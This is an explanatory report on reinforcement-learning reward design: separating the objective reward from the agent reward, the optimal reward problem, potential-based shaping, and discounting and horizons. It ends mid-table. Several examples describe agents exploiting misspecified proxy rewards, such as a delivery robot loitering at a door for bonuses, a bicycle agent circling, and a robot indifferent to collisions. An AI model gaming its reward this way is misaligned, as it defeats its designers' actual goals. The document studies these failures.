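# Reward confounding and the objective performance of reinforcement learning agents

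## The two jobs of a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. In most work, the designer writes one reward function to express what the program is for, and the learning algorithm maximises it. Around 2010, a group at the University of Michigan that included Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Sorg argued that this function does two separate jobs, and that giving each job its own function can produce a better program. Later work on badly specified rewards, by contrast, describes how performance can become much worse when the reward correlates with what the designer wants but differs from it. Both lines of work concern the difference between the reward a program is trained to maximise and the reward used to judge it.

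### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office at the far end of a building. The robot's control program is the *agent*, and the corridors, doors and parcels are its *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (its location, whether it holds a parcel) and takes an action (move north, hand over the parcel), and the environment changes in response. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The *state* is the summary of the past that the policy uses to choose. In the most general treatment, it is the whole history of observations and actions.

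The *reward function* attaches a number to each state. Suppose the robot earns 1 on each step that completes a delivery and 0 on every other step. To compare one day's work with another, the designer also needs a rule for accumulating these numbers, and the result is the *return*. Writing r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, the common choices are:

- the sum over N steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N;
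- the average per step, which is that sum divided by N, often in the limit as N grows without end;
- the discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

The *horizon* is the number of steps that count toward the return. If a round trip takes 40 steps and the horizon is 1,000, a robot that makes no mistakes completes 25 deliveries, for a summed return of 25 and an average of 0.025 per step. Chance also affects the return (a door sticks, a random move goes wrong), so designers usually care about *expected* return, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

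The *discount factor* γ reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, it counts only about 0.00003 times as much, so the robot has almost no incentive to pursue it. Horizon is easily confused with planning depth, the number of steps an agent looks ahead before it acts. A robot that looks three steps ahead may still be evaluated on its rewards over 1,000 steps.

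### Evaluation and guidance

After the 1,000 steps, the designer evaluates the robot by counting the deliveries. The designer could do this on paper, with no effect on the robot.

Inside the robot, reward has a different role. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that the Michigan group used in several experiments, shows it plainly. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a): how much discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step it adjusts one entry:

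new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries a random one.

In one experiment in his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.99 and started every entry at 0. With those settings, the robot's first delivery raises the entry for "hand over the parcel at the office door" to 0.1, and the others stay at 0. The second delivery raises the entry for the move that led to the door to 0.0099. The effect moves back along the corridor one move per delivery, so with 20 steps between the mail room and the office, it takes about 20 deliveries to reach the mail room. Until then, the robot leaves the mail room more or less at random.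 Even a flawless robot makes only 25 deliveries in the whole horizon.

The formula contains r, which need not be the designer's count of deliveries. For example, the designer might add 0.05 to r for every step the robot stands at the right door with a parcel, to mark that door, but still judge the robot by deliveries alone. The designer then has an *objective reward* for judging the robot and an *agent reward* that enters the learning rule. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these two jobs evaluation and guidance. It describes the objective reward as a record of the designer's preferences and the agent reward as a parameter of the agent that the designer is free to set.

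The two jobs have different requirements. An evaluation has to reflect the designer's purpose accurately, but it can come late and infrequently. Guidance has to reach a particular learner often enough, and soon enough, to change what it does. The same function is probably not always best at both.

Most designers use one reward function for both jobs, partly because, as *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) observes, researchers have largely taken the reward function as given, as part of the problem. Using one is also simpler. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) grant that equating the agent's goals with the designer's is a powerful constraint on design, and that dropping it makes the design process more complex. A third reason is the *reward hypothesis*, a background assumption of the field that all goals and purposes amount to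 maximising the expected sum of some scalar reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines this assumption through a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, and begins by asking what a task is for Alice. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that Alice can write her goal as a reward, not that Bob learns best from that reward.

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning also makes this choice a little harder to see, because it shows reward coming from the environment. Sorg points out that an external critic that supplies reward rarely exists. Designers build the critic along with the rest of the machine. In the delivery robot, it would be a few lines of code that detect an empty gripper at the right door.

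The Michigan work began with a parallel in animals. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats evolution as the designer. Reproductive success is the standard for evaluating an animal, while the reward signals that guide it arise inside the animal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues note that children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. They think it more likely that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because it tended to bring benefits later.

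### Taking the queen

Sorg gives the example of a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. The obvious critic rewards a win and punishes a loss. But the program then gets no feedback until the game ends, and such sparse reward takes a planning algorithm a lot of computation to account for and is hard for a learning algorithm to use. Sorg suggests that it might help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen. Winning is still the objective, and the queen bonus provides guidance by rewarding a subgoal that tends to lie on the way to a win. The program receives this bonus much closer to the moves that earned it than it would the reward for winning.

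*Goals and Rewards*, a set of online study notes, uses the same game to give the opposite advice. It recommends rewarding a win with 1, a draw with 0 and a loss with −1, and giving nothing for captures, because the program may pursue captures even when doing so loses the game.

Which advice is better depends on the size of the bonus and on the program. For example, suppose the program can settle into one of two styles. A patient style wins 60% of games, loses 40% and takes the queen in half of all games. A greedy style wins 50%, loses 50% and takes the queen in 90%. With a bonus of b for the queen, the patient style earns an average of 0.2 + 0.5b per game and the greedy style earns 0.9b. The patient style earns more when b is below 0.5. Above that, a program that maximises its reward perfectly will play the greedy style and win less often.

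By this arithmetic, a perfect maximiser already plays the patient style without the bonus, so adding the bonus can only leave its play unchanged or make it worse. The bonus can help only programs that would not have found the patient style from wins and losses in the time they had.

### Two meanings of "confounded"

Sorg and his co-authors call a reward *confounded* when the agent reward equals the objective reward. They call giving the agent a separately chosen reward *breaking the confound*. The word fits because, when one function does both jobs, a designer who changes it to help the agent learn also changes the standard of success, and can no longer tell from the score whether the agent got better.

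The term "confounded" can describe returns as well as rewards. Sorg notes that designers often train Q-learning agents on discounted return and then evaluate them on undiscounted reward, in which case the reward is confounded but the return is not. Here, "confounded reward" refers to the reward alone, so an agent that learns from the objective reward has a confounded reward whatever its discount factor.

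Elsewhere, "confounded" has its ordinary statistical sense and describes a reward mixed up with a feature that merely accompanies success. For example, if people compare pairs of written answers and the better answers happen to be longer, a model trained on those comparisons may learn to score length. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* studies this kind of error, which it calls causal confusion. Its learned rewards had minimal error on test data but failed on states unlike those in training, and the agents that optimised them performed poorly. This report uses the term *confounding feature* for something like answer length.

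The two senses are close to opposites. In the Michigan sense, a confounded reward is the objective, so there is no gap between agent reward and objective reward until the confound is broken. A reward that has absorbed a confounding feature misrepresents the objective, and removing that feature narrows the gap.

Sorg describes a designer who punishes a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the reward didn't penalize that. He sets this difficulty aside and assumes that designers know their own preferences. When that assumption fails, the agent learns from a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for an objective that nobody has managed to write down or measure completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses "proxy" in this sense. A *correlated proxy* correlates positively with the objective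 reward on the behaviour of some reference policy.

The literature has several names for the same pair of functions:

| Work | What judges the behaviour | What steers the learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorg and colleagues | objective reward | internal reward |
| Sorg | objective or designer reward | agent reward |
| Singh and colleagues | fitness function | primary reward function |
| Marklund and colleagues | true reward | proxy reward |

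### Two questions about the gap

According to the Michigan group, an agent reward that differs from the objective reward can improve objective return when the agent is *bounded*, meaning that limits on its planning, memory, model or learning time keep it from maximising the reward it receives. An agent without such limits should gain nothing from a separate reward, since it would maximise the objective reward unaided. Sorg and colleagues state this as a conjecture, and one of their experiments fits it. In a small simulated world where the agent searched for food, a separate reward stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough ahead to reach food from anywhere. Choosing a good agent reward for a given bounded agent is then itself an optimisation problem.

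Rewarding an agent for something other than the true goal can lower its objective return, as the delivery robot's door bonus does. A robot that delivers earns 1.05 per 40-step round trip, or about 0.026 per step. A robot that stands at the door holding its parcel earns 0.05 per step, nearly twice as much, and delivers nothing. The bonus was only a twentieth of the reward for a delivery, and the designer added it to speed up learning, which Marklund and colleagues describe as a common reason for rewarding means as well as ends. They prove for a three-state environment that even a slight confusion of this kind can leave the agent with the worst average true reward that any policy could get. An environment is prone to this problem when the agent cannot visit the high-reward states often and can linger in a state on the way to them that has low true reward. The robot's building has both properties.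 It is much less clear how common such environments are outside examples built to show the problem.

The same kind of bonus can help or harm an agent's performance. Singh and colleagues simulated an animal that had to open a box and eat at the next step, before its prey escaped, and they scored it only on food eaten. They tried 54,000 reward functions. The best ones rewarded opening a box as well as eating, and the animal ate more under them than under any reward based on eating alone. Under some of the others, it kept the boxes open even more of the time but did not eat.

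## Choosing the agent's reward to serve the designer's objective

Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function under which the box-opening animal ate the most. This search is an instance of the *optimal reward problem*, which is to find, among the agent rewards a designer is willing to consider, the one that leads to the highest expected objective return.

### The optimal reward problem

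Sorg writes the problem as a single equation, here in slightly simplified notation:

R* = argmax over R in ℛ of E[ U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

The symbols are easiest to read from the inside out:

- G(R) is the agent with reward R. Everything else about the agent, such as its algorithm, learning rate and planning depth, stays fixed.
- M is the environment, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the random history of observations and actions that results when the agent acts in it. The expression h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ means that h is one such history.
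- U(h) is the objective return of that history.
- E is the expected value over all such histories.
- ℛ is the search set, the collection of agent rewards under consideration.
- "argmax" picks out the reward that makes the average largest. That reward is R*, the optimal reward.

R appears in only one place, inside the agent. It changes what the agent does, which changes the history and so the objective return.

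Singh and colleagues first posed the problem with evolution as the designer. They replaced U with a *fitness function*, which assigns one number to a whole lifetime. They also used a probability distribution over environments, because the same inborn reward has to serve animals born into different surroundings. Sorg uses a single environment, but the two versions are equivalent because a single environment can begin by randomly drawing the agent's surroundings.

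In one simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, an animal lived in a small grid with food and water in two corners, which varied from one environment to the next. The animal gained fitness only by eating, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst. The reward could include the need for water because that need was the same in every environment, but the water's location varied, so each animal had to learn it during its lifetime. The process therefore involves two nested searches, an outer one for a reward and an inner one in which the agent learns under that reward.

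### What the guarantee covers

Let J(R) be the expected objective return of the agent with reward R. By definition, the optimal reward R* maximizes J over the search set. If the set contains the objective reward R_O, which is the conventional choice, then J(R*) ≥ J(R_O), so the agent does at least as well in expectation with R* as with R_O.

The proof assumes only that the set has a best member, as any finite set does, and nothing about how the agent works. The guarantee holds even when the agent discounts future reward and the designer does not. It is rather weak, though, because the inequality also holds when the set contains only the objective reward, in which case the designer gains nothing. Experiments are needed to determine how large the gain is in practice.

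The guarantee also doesn't account for the computation needed to find R*. For a grid world in which an agent could eat worms or fish, Sorg tried 39 values for each of three levels of hunger, or 59,319 reward functions. Running the agent once for 50,000 steps under each function would take almost 3 billion steps, and a single run gives only a noisy estimate of average performance.

Because of that noise, the designer may pick the wrong reward. Suppose the objective reward leads to an average of 25 deliveries a day and another reward leads to 24. In a short test, the second may outscore the first by luck, and a designer who picks it gets a worse robot. Testing more candidates gives more chances for a lucky score. Searching in a simulator that differs from the real building adds another error, because the inequality holds only for the environment M in the equation. Sorg accordingly describes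 the rewards in his experiments as approximately optimal, and Singh and colleagues note that their arguments need only rewards that are better than others, not the best possible one.

### Limited and unlimited agents

A designer can also improve an agent through choices besides its reward, from the type of algorithm to the learning rate, all of which Sorg represents with the single symbol θ. Only some of these choices are feasible, because computers have finite speed and memory. The unbounded set, by contrast, contains every possible rule for turning a history into action probabilities, however much computation the rule requires.

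This gives four agents, each the best of its kind by expected objective return:

| | Best θ the designer can afford | Best θ without any limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective reward** | bounded-conventional agent | unbounded-conventional agent |
| **Optimal reward** | bounded-optimal agent | unbounded-optimal agent |

Moving right or down in the table adds agents to the set the designer chooses from, so the best agent in the set can't get worse. The bounded-conventional agent therefore scores no higher than either of its neighbours, and neither neighbour scores higher than the unbounded-optimal agent.

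The two unbounded agents have the same expected objective return. Any agent, whatever its reward, is a rule that maps histories to action probabilities. The unbounded set contains all such rules, including the one with the highest expected objective return, so the designer can select that rule directly and no change of reward can improve on it. Sorg and colleagues conjectured this equality in 2010, but Sorg states it outright in his thesis, where it follows from his definition of the unbounded set. Most of the group's experiments address the separate claim that the bounded-optimal agent often does strictly better than the bounded-conventional one, which does need evidence.

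"Unbounded" is a very strong condition here, and meeting it takes more than a fast computer. If the environment begins with a random draw, an unbounded agent has to learn the result as efficiently as probability theory allows. An agent that plans perfectly for the wrong return also does not meet the condition. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers one delivery now to two deliveries seven steps later, since 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. A designer who counts deliveries without discounting could improve this agent by changing its reward.

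The 2010 paper has another column for agents whose θ the designer fixed by habit or after a partial search. The experiments compare these agents because finding the best feasible θ is usually intractable. The ordering doesn't establish whether such an agent gains more from a better reward or from better settings. If a better reward improves a badly tuned agent, tuning θ might therefore have produced the same gain. Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that a better-chosen θ gives a closer estimate of the gain they want to measure.

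### An illustrative corridor

The following example is invented, but its numbers are exact. A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but stepping left in cell 0 leaves it there. The objective reward is 1 for reaching cell 5, where the task ends, and the designer wants the agent to get there quickly.

The agent has the map but plans only two steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99 so that reaching the reward sooner gives a higher return. From cell 3 its plans can reach the reward, so it goes straight there. From cells 0, 1 and 2 no two-step plan earns any reward, so it moves at random.

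Let e₀, e₁ and e₂ be the average number of steps it needs to reach cell 3 from each of those cells. Each random move takes one step and then leaves the agent in one of two places with equal probability:

- e₀ = 1 + ½e₀ + ½e₁
- e₁ = 1 + ½e₀ + ½e₂
- e₂ = 1 + ½e₁

The solution is e₀ = 12, e₁ = 10 and e₂ = 6. Including the last two steps, the agent needs 14 steps on average from the start.

Now add a bonus of 0.01 to the agent reward for every step to the right. Two steps to the right are then the best plan from every cell where the agent used to wander, and it arrives in 5 steps, the fewest possible. A planner that looks five steps ahead can foresee the reward from cell 0 and needs 5 steps with or without the bonus. The same calculation works for other planning depths:

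| Steps the planner looks ahead | Average steps, objective reward | Average steps, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always random) | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 21 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bonus helps an agent that uses its reward to plan but doesn't plan far enough ahead. It doesn't help an agent that never uses its reward or one that already plans far enough. Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in their food-search experiment and expect it to hold for other kinds of limits.

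The size of the bonus also matters. With a bonus of 0.05, the two-step planner still walks straight to cell 5, but the five-step planner never gets past cell 4. From there, finishing at once earns 1.05, while stepping back and forth twice before finishing earns about 1.11 because it collects more bonuses. The planner therefore steps back to cell 3, returns to cell 4 and faces the same choice again. This reward is ideal for the short-sighted agent but makes the more capable one fail, so the optimal reward has to be defined for a particular agent.

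### Rewards that keep the best policy unchanged

A well-known experiment produced behaviour similar to the pacing planner's. Sorg recounts that Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles until they also penalised it for travelling in the wrong direction.

Researchers use the term *reward shaping* for adding such bonuses to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that rules out this failure. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that roughly indicates how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

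F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the corridor, let the potential be 0.05 times the cell number in cells 0 to 4, and 0 in cell 5, where the task is over. Stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.048. Stepping back earns 0.99 × 0.15 − 0.20, or about −0.052. Pacing now loses a little each time.

The general reason is that the extra rewards cancel in the discounted sum, where each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. For a complete trip from cell 0 to cell 5, this is zero whatever route the agent took, so a perfect maximiser ranks complete trips exactly as before. More generally, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it.

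*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The corridor's 0.01 bonus isn't of the potential form, and it does no harm only because the agent loses more by delaying its arrival than it gains from the extra bonuses.

The potential also helps the two-step planner. When its lookahead ends short of cell 5, the leftover term γ²Φ(last state) favours plans that end further to the right, so it too arrives in 5 steps.

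For agents that learn from a table of estimates, shaping amounts to a better starting point. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The correction that Q-learning makes after a step depends on the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence:

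- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)
- with the raised table: r + γ · max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same quantity, so after identical experiences the two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) in each state. Because that difference is the same for every action in the state, it doesn't affect which action looks best, and the usual ways of choosing actions give both agents the same probabilities.

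*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), whose title uses "confounded" in a causal sense unrelated to the Michigan one, calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. The requirement of identical experiences seems less demanding than it sounds, because two agents that start in the same state with the same action probabilities will produce the same histories equally often, and each new step keeps them matched. The restriction to tables matters more, and Wiewiora notes that shaping may still offer a further benefit when the states are continuous and no table can list them.

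Poor initial value estimates can also slow a shaped learner. Wiewiora points out that if the estimates are too low, the agent may take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a 25-by-25 grid in which the potential was each state's true optimal value, the best information a designer could supply. Even then, the speed of learning depended on the initial estimates.

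Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for any agent, but a bounded agent may never get near that policy. The optimal reward is chosen for a particular agent, and may lead it towards a policy that is suboptimal for the designer's objective if that is the best this agent can do. The optimal reward can still be a potential-based one. Sorg shows that for an agent like the one in the corridor, which computes every outcome exactly up to a fixed depth, shaping with the best potential does as well as any reward.

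Planners that estimate outcomes from random samples make errors throughout the plan, not only at its end. If two routes lead from the same start to the same finish in the same number of steps, a potential adds the same amount to both, whatever its values. A general reward can favour one route over the other and so steer the agent away from places where its estimates are poor.

### Whether an objective can be written as a reward

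All of this takes for granted that the designer's preferences can be written as an objective reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when that is possible. They start from preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and use four conditions from the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
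- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in a circle.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when the designer mixes each with the same third option in the same proportion.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions are enough to give every history a utility, and the reward for a step is then the amount by which the step raises that utility. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Sorg's formulation allows this, so the four conditions come close to justifying it. Most algorithms, however, are designed for a reward that depends only on the latest step, and Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, to obtain one. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor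 that depends only on the step. That factor is the discount. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and they extend the result to a designer who may observe more than the agent does.

Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of collisions is at most one a day. Plan A makes 10 deliveries a day with no collisions. Plan B makes 20 with two collisions, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose a coin is flipped each morning, and the robot follows its plan on heads and stays idle on tails. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries and no collisions, while plan B averages 10 deliveries and one collision, which is within the limit. The designer now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar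 example to show that hard limits on an average can also violate continuity.

A designer who would refuse even a tiny risk of injury, no matter how many deliveries it allowed, also violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) represents such preferences with an ordered list of rewards, in which a later reward matters only when the earlier ones are tied. Completeness fails when the designer has no view on how two goods compare, which is different from thinking them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward cannot encode goals that involve such incomparable values.

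The conditions also depend on what it means to prefer a policy. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if, from some point on, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this as a natural reading but only one of several. They also argue that reward numbers have no meaning apart from the preferences they express, so two reward functions with the same ranking mean the same thing.

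Subtracting 0.01 from the reward at every step doesn't affect evaluation, because it leaves the designer's ranking of equally long histories unchanged. But it does affect how the reward guides learning. For a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.99, it lowers the long-run value of every action by 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. If the agent's value table starts at zero, its initial estimates are then too high by an additional 1, so the agent spends more of its early steps trying actions it hasn't tried before.

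Even when the preferences satisfy every condition, the designer has to write the reward correctly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that this is too difficult in practice and that the agent therefore optimises a proxy reward. In that case, the guarantee for R* applies only to performance as measured by the written reward. If that reward omits collisions, the search will select whichever agent reward yields the most deliveries, regardless of how many people the robot hits.

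## Measuring objective return over different horizons

To turn an objective reward into a single score, the designer has to choose a rule for accumulating it, such as the sum, the long-run average or the discounted sum. Sorg calls this rule the *accumulation function*. Two designers who agree on the reward for every step may still rank the same agents differently if they choose different accumulation functions.

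### Three ways to add up the same rewards

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent makes only one choice, at the start. The returns they report match three simple streams of reward. Option A gives a reward of 2 per step from the third step on, option B gives 10 per step from the sixth, and option C gives 11 per step from the seventh.

| Accumulation function | A | B | C | Best |
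|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Sum over 10 steps | 16 | 50 | 44 | B |
| Sum over 1,000 steps | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 | C |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | B |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | A |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 | 11 | C |

Kaelbling and colleagues say B is the best option over 1,000 steps, but this looks like a mistake. C starts one step after B but then earns 1 more per step, so it catches up after 16 steps and stays ahead.

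The finite sum works well when the designer knows how long the agent will run. It also makes the best action depend on the time left. For example, a delivery robot with ten steps left gains nothing by heading to a mail room 20 steps away for another parcel. The long-run average can be used without an end date, but no finite stretch of reward affects it. A robot that drops parcels for a month before it learns to grip them has the same long-run average as one that never dropped any. The discounted sum puts most of its weight on the early steps.

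It also matters whether a learning agent's score includes the time it spent learning. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), researchers typically measure final performance as the average return over the last several episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. That average doesn't reflect how long the agent took to reach that level. The Michigan group counts every step from the first. Singh and colleagues argue that performance over the agent's whole lifetime is what matters, and that it usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on how well it finally performs.

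Counting the reward from every step is closely related to measuring *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the start. The optimal expected return is the same for every agent in a given environment over a given horizon, so the agent with the highest expected return also has the lowest regret.

A horizon that is too short can completely hide a difference between reward functions. In one version of the box-opening experiment, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so every reward function scored zero over that period. Over the full lifetime, the best reward functions were those that had led the animal to practise opening boxes before they contained food.

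### Agents that discount for designers who do not

The mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted evaluation arises partly because, in many environments, Q-learning needs a discount factor below 1 to guarantee convergence. For example, the box-opening animal learned with γ = 0.99, but its score was not discounted.

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) show how this mismatch can lead to the wrong choice. An agent can go left and earn 0.5 on each of two steps, or go right and earn 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. Going right has the higher total, 2 against 1. With discounting, left is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and right is worth 2γ, so the agent goes left whenever γ is below 1/3. In a larger example, the reward was −1 for each step toward a goal but −0.5 for each step in a puddle on the way. With γ below about 0.7, the agent stayed in the puddle and ended with a total of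 −11, when the best possible was −6.5.

In finite tasks like these, there is always a critical discount factor above which the best policy for the discounted sum is also best for the undiscounted total. But raising γ often fails as a remedy for agents built on neural networks. Tessler and Mannor trained an agent to control a simulated hopping robot with various discount factors between 0.9 and 1, and measured its performance by the undiscounted total. Performance peaked at a discount factor of about 0.99, because lower values made the agent too short-sighted and higher values made learning unstable.

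In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) found much the same with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on several simulated robots. They tried five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 in the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward. The best was always below 1, even though the objective had no discounting. Part of the reason is noise, since an undiscounted estimate includes the randomness of every later reward. Discounting still helped after they reduced this noise, and they present evidence that it is also harder for neural networks to learn useful internal features when the values they predict depend on rewards further ahead.

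Lowering the discount factor can improve undiscounted return even in long tasks, where discounting makes distant rewards count for very little. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.00004 of its value. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) tested three tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps, and lower discount factors improved the final undiscounted score on all three. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this benefit as a general observation and notes that designers now set or learn the discount factor for their own purposes.

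These results resemble the Michigan group's reward claim that a limited agent can do better on the objective when it pursues something slightly different. Sorg keeps the agent's accumulation function fixed in his searches, partly because the learning algorithm often determines it.

In principle, a designer can cancel the discounting exactly by dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ, so that the discounted sum of the new rewards equals the undiscounted sum of the old ones. The agent then needs to know what step it is on, because the same event earns a different reward at different times. The method also brings back the problem that discounting was meant to solve, because at γ = 0.99 the reward at step 1,000, along with any noise in it, has to be about 23,000 times larger. Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable substitute reward exists for any γ above zero. The substitute they trained improved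 the hopping robot's total for discount factors up to 0.99, but did not fix the instability above that.

### The Fish-or-Bait experiment

Sorg tested how the optimal reward depends on the horizon in Fish-or-Bait, a 6-by-6 grid world with barriers, an endless supply of worms in the top right corner, and an endless supply of fish in the bottom right corner. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. It can carry one worm at a time and needs one to catch and eat a fish. If it eats away from the fish while carrying a worm, it swallows the worm.

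The objective reward is 0.04 for eating a worm, 1.0 for eating a fish, and 0 on all other steps. A fish is worth 25 worms, but learning to get one is much harder. To eat worms, an agent only has to find the right corner and stay there, whereas to keep eating fish it has to pick up a worm, carry it past the barriers without eating it, eat the fish, and go back for another worm.

The agent is a Q-learner with the settings given earlier for the delivery robot, and it takes a random action on 10% of steps. It observes its location, whether it is carrying a worm, and what, if anything, it has just eaten. The candidate agent rewards are the 59,319 mentioned earlier. Each assigns one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm, and one to all other steps.

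Sorg compared the best of these candidates with the best version of the objective reward. A constant added to every reward affects how a Q-learner explores, so he searched for the best constant separately at each horizon. This makes the comparison fairer than using the raw values 1.0, 0.04 and 0.

The horizons ran from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in increments of 1,000. Each horizon was a separate experiment with its own search for a reward, and the plotted scores are means over 200 runs. The reward can therefore change from one point to the next in the plot of score against horizon, whereas a learning curve follows an agent with one fixed reward through time. The agent has no clock and never observes the horizon, so with a fixed reward it behaves the same way for its first 10,000 steps whether it will run for 10,000 or 50,000. Each point is thus the score at that step on the best learning curve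 for that horizon.

The optimal reward produced a higher return than the best objective reward at every horizon, although both returns may be overestimated because the rewards were selected using noisy averages. At horizons up to 25,000 steps, the difference was small, and almost all of the optimal-reward agent's return came from worms. At 26,000 steps, that agent switched to getting almost all of its return from fish, and its lead rose sharply. The objective-reward agent made the same switch only at about 40,000 steps, and the lead stayed at roughly 450 from then on.

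The rewards that produced this behaviour are stranger than the behaviour itself:

| Horizon | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 12,000 | small, positive | zero |
| about 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | strongly negative | strongly positive |

The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For shorter horizons, the reward for fish hardly matters. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, so the optimal reward for eating fish is negative, even though the designer values fish most. At longer horizons, fishing is worth learning, and the optimal reward for eating worms is negative, even though the designer values worms a little, because an agent that eats its worms has no bait to catch fish.

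The objective reward can't do this, because adding a constant never changes the order of fish and worms. It can at most make worms slightly unattractive compared with the agent's initial estimates of zero. At about 40,000 steps, the best constant changes so that a worm earns slightly less than zero instead of slightly more, and the agent becomes less likely to spend its early steps trying worms.

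### A rough break-even calculation

A simple model reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose that a worm eater earns b per step from the start, and that an angler earns nothing for L steps while it learns and then f per step. Over a horizon of H steps, the worm eater collects bH and the angler collects f(H − L). The two are equal when

H = Lf / (f − b)

Sorg reports a learning time of about 12,000 steps, a rate of 0.04 for worms, and a switch at 26,000 steps. Solving for f gives 0.04 × 26,000 / 14,000, or about 0.074 per step, which is one fish every 13 or 14 steps. If an agent with the objective reward fishes at the same rate once it has learned, a switch at 40,000 steps implies that it takes about 18,500 steps to learn. The fishing rate and the 18,500 steps are estimates from a model that ignores the time it takes to find the worms and any reward the angler earns while learning.

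The model's totals, to the nearest 10, are:

| Horizon | Worms throughout | Fishing after 12,000 steps | Fishing after about 18,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 800 | 590 | 110 |
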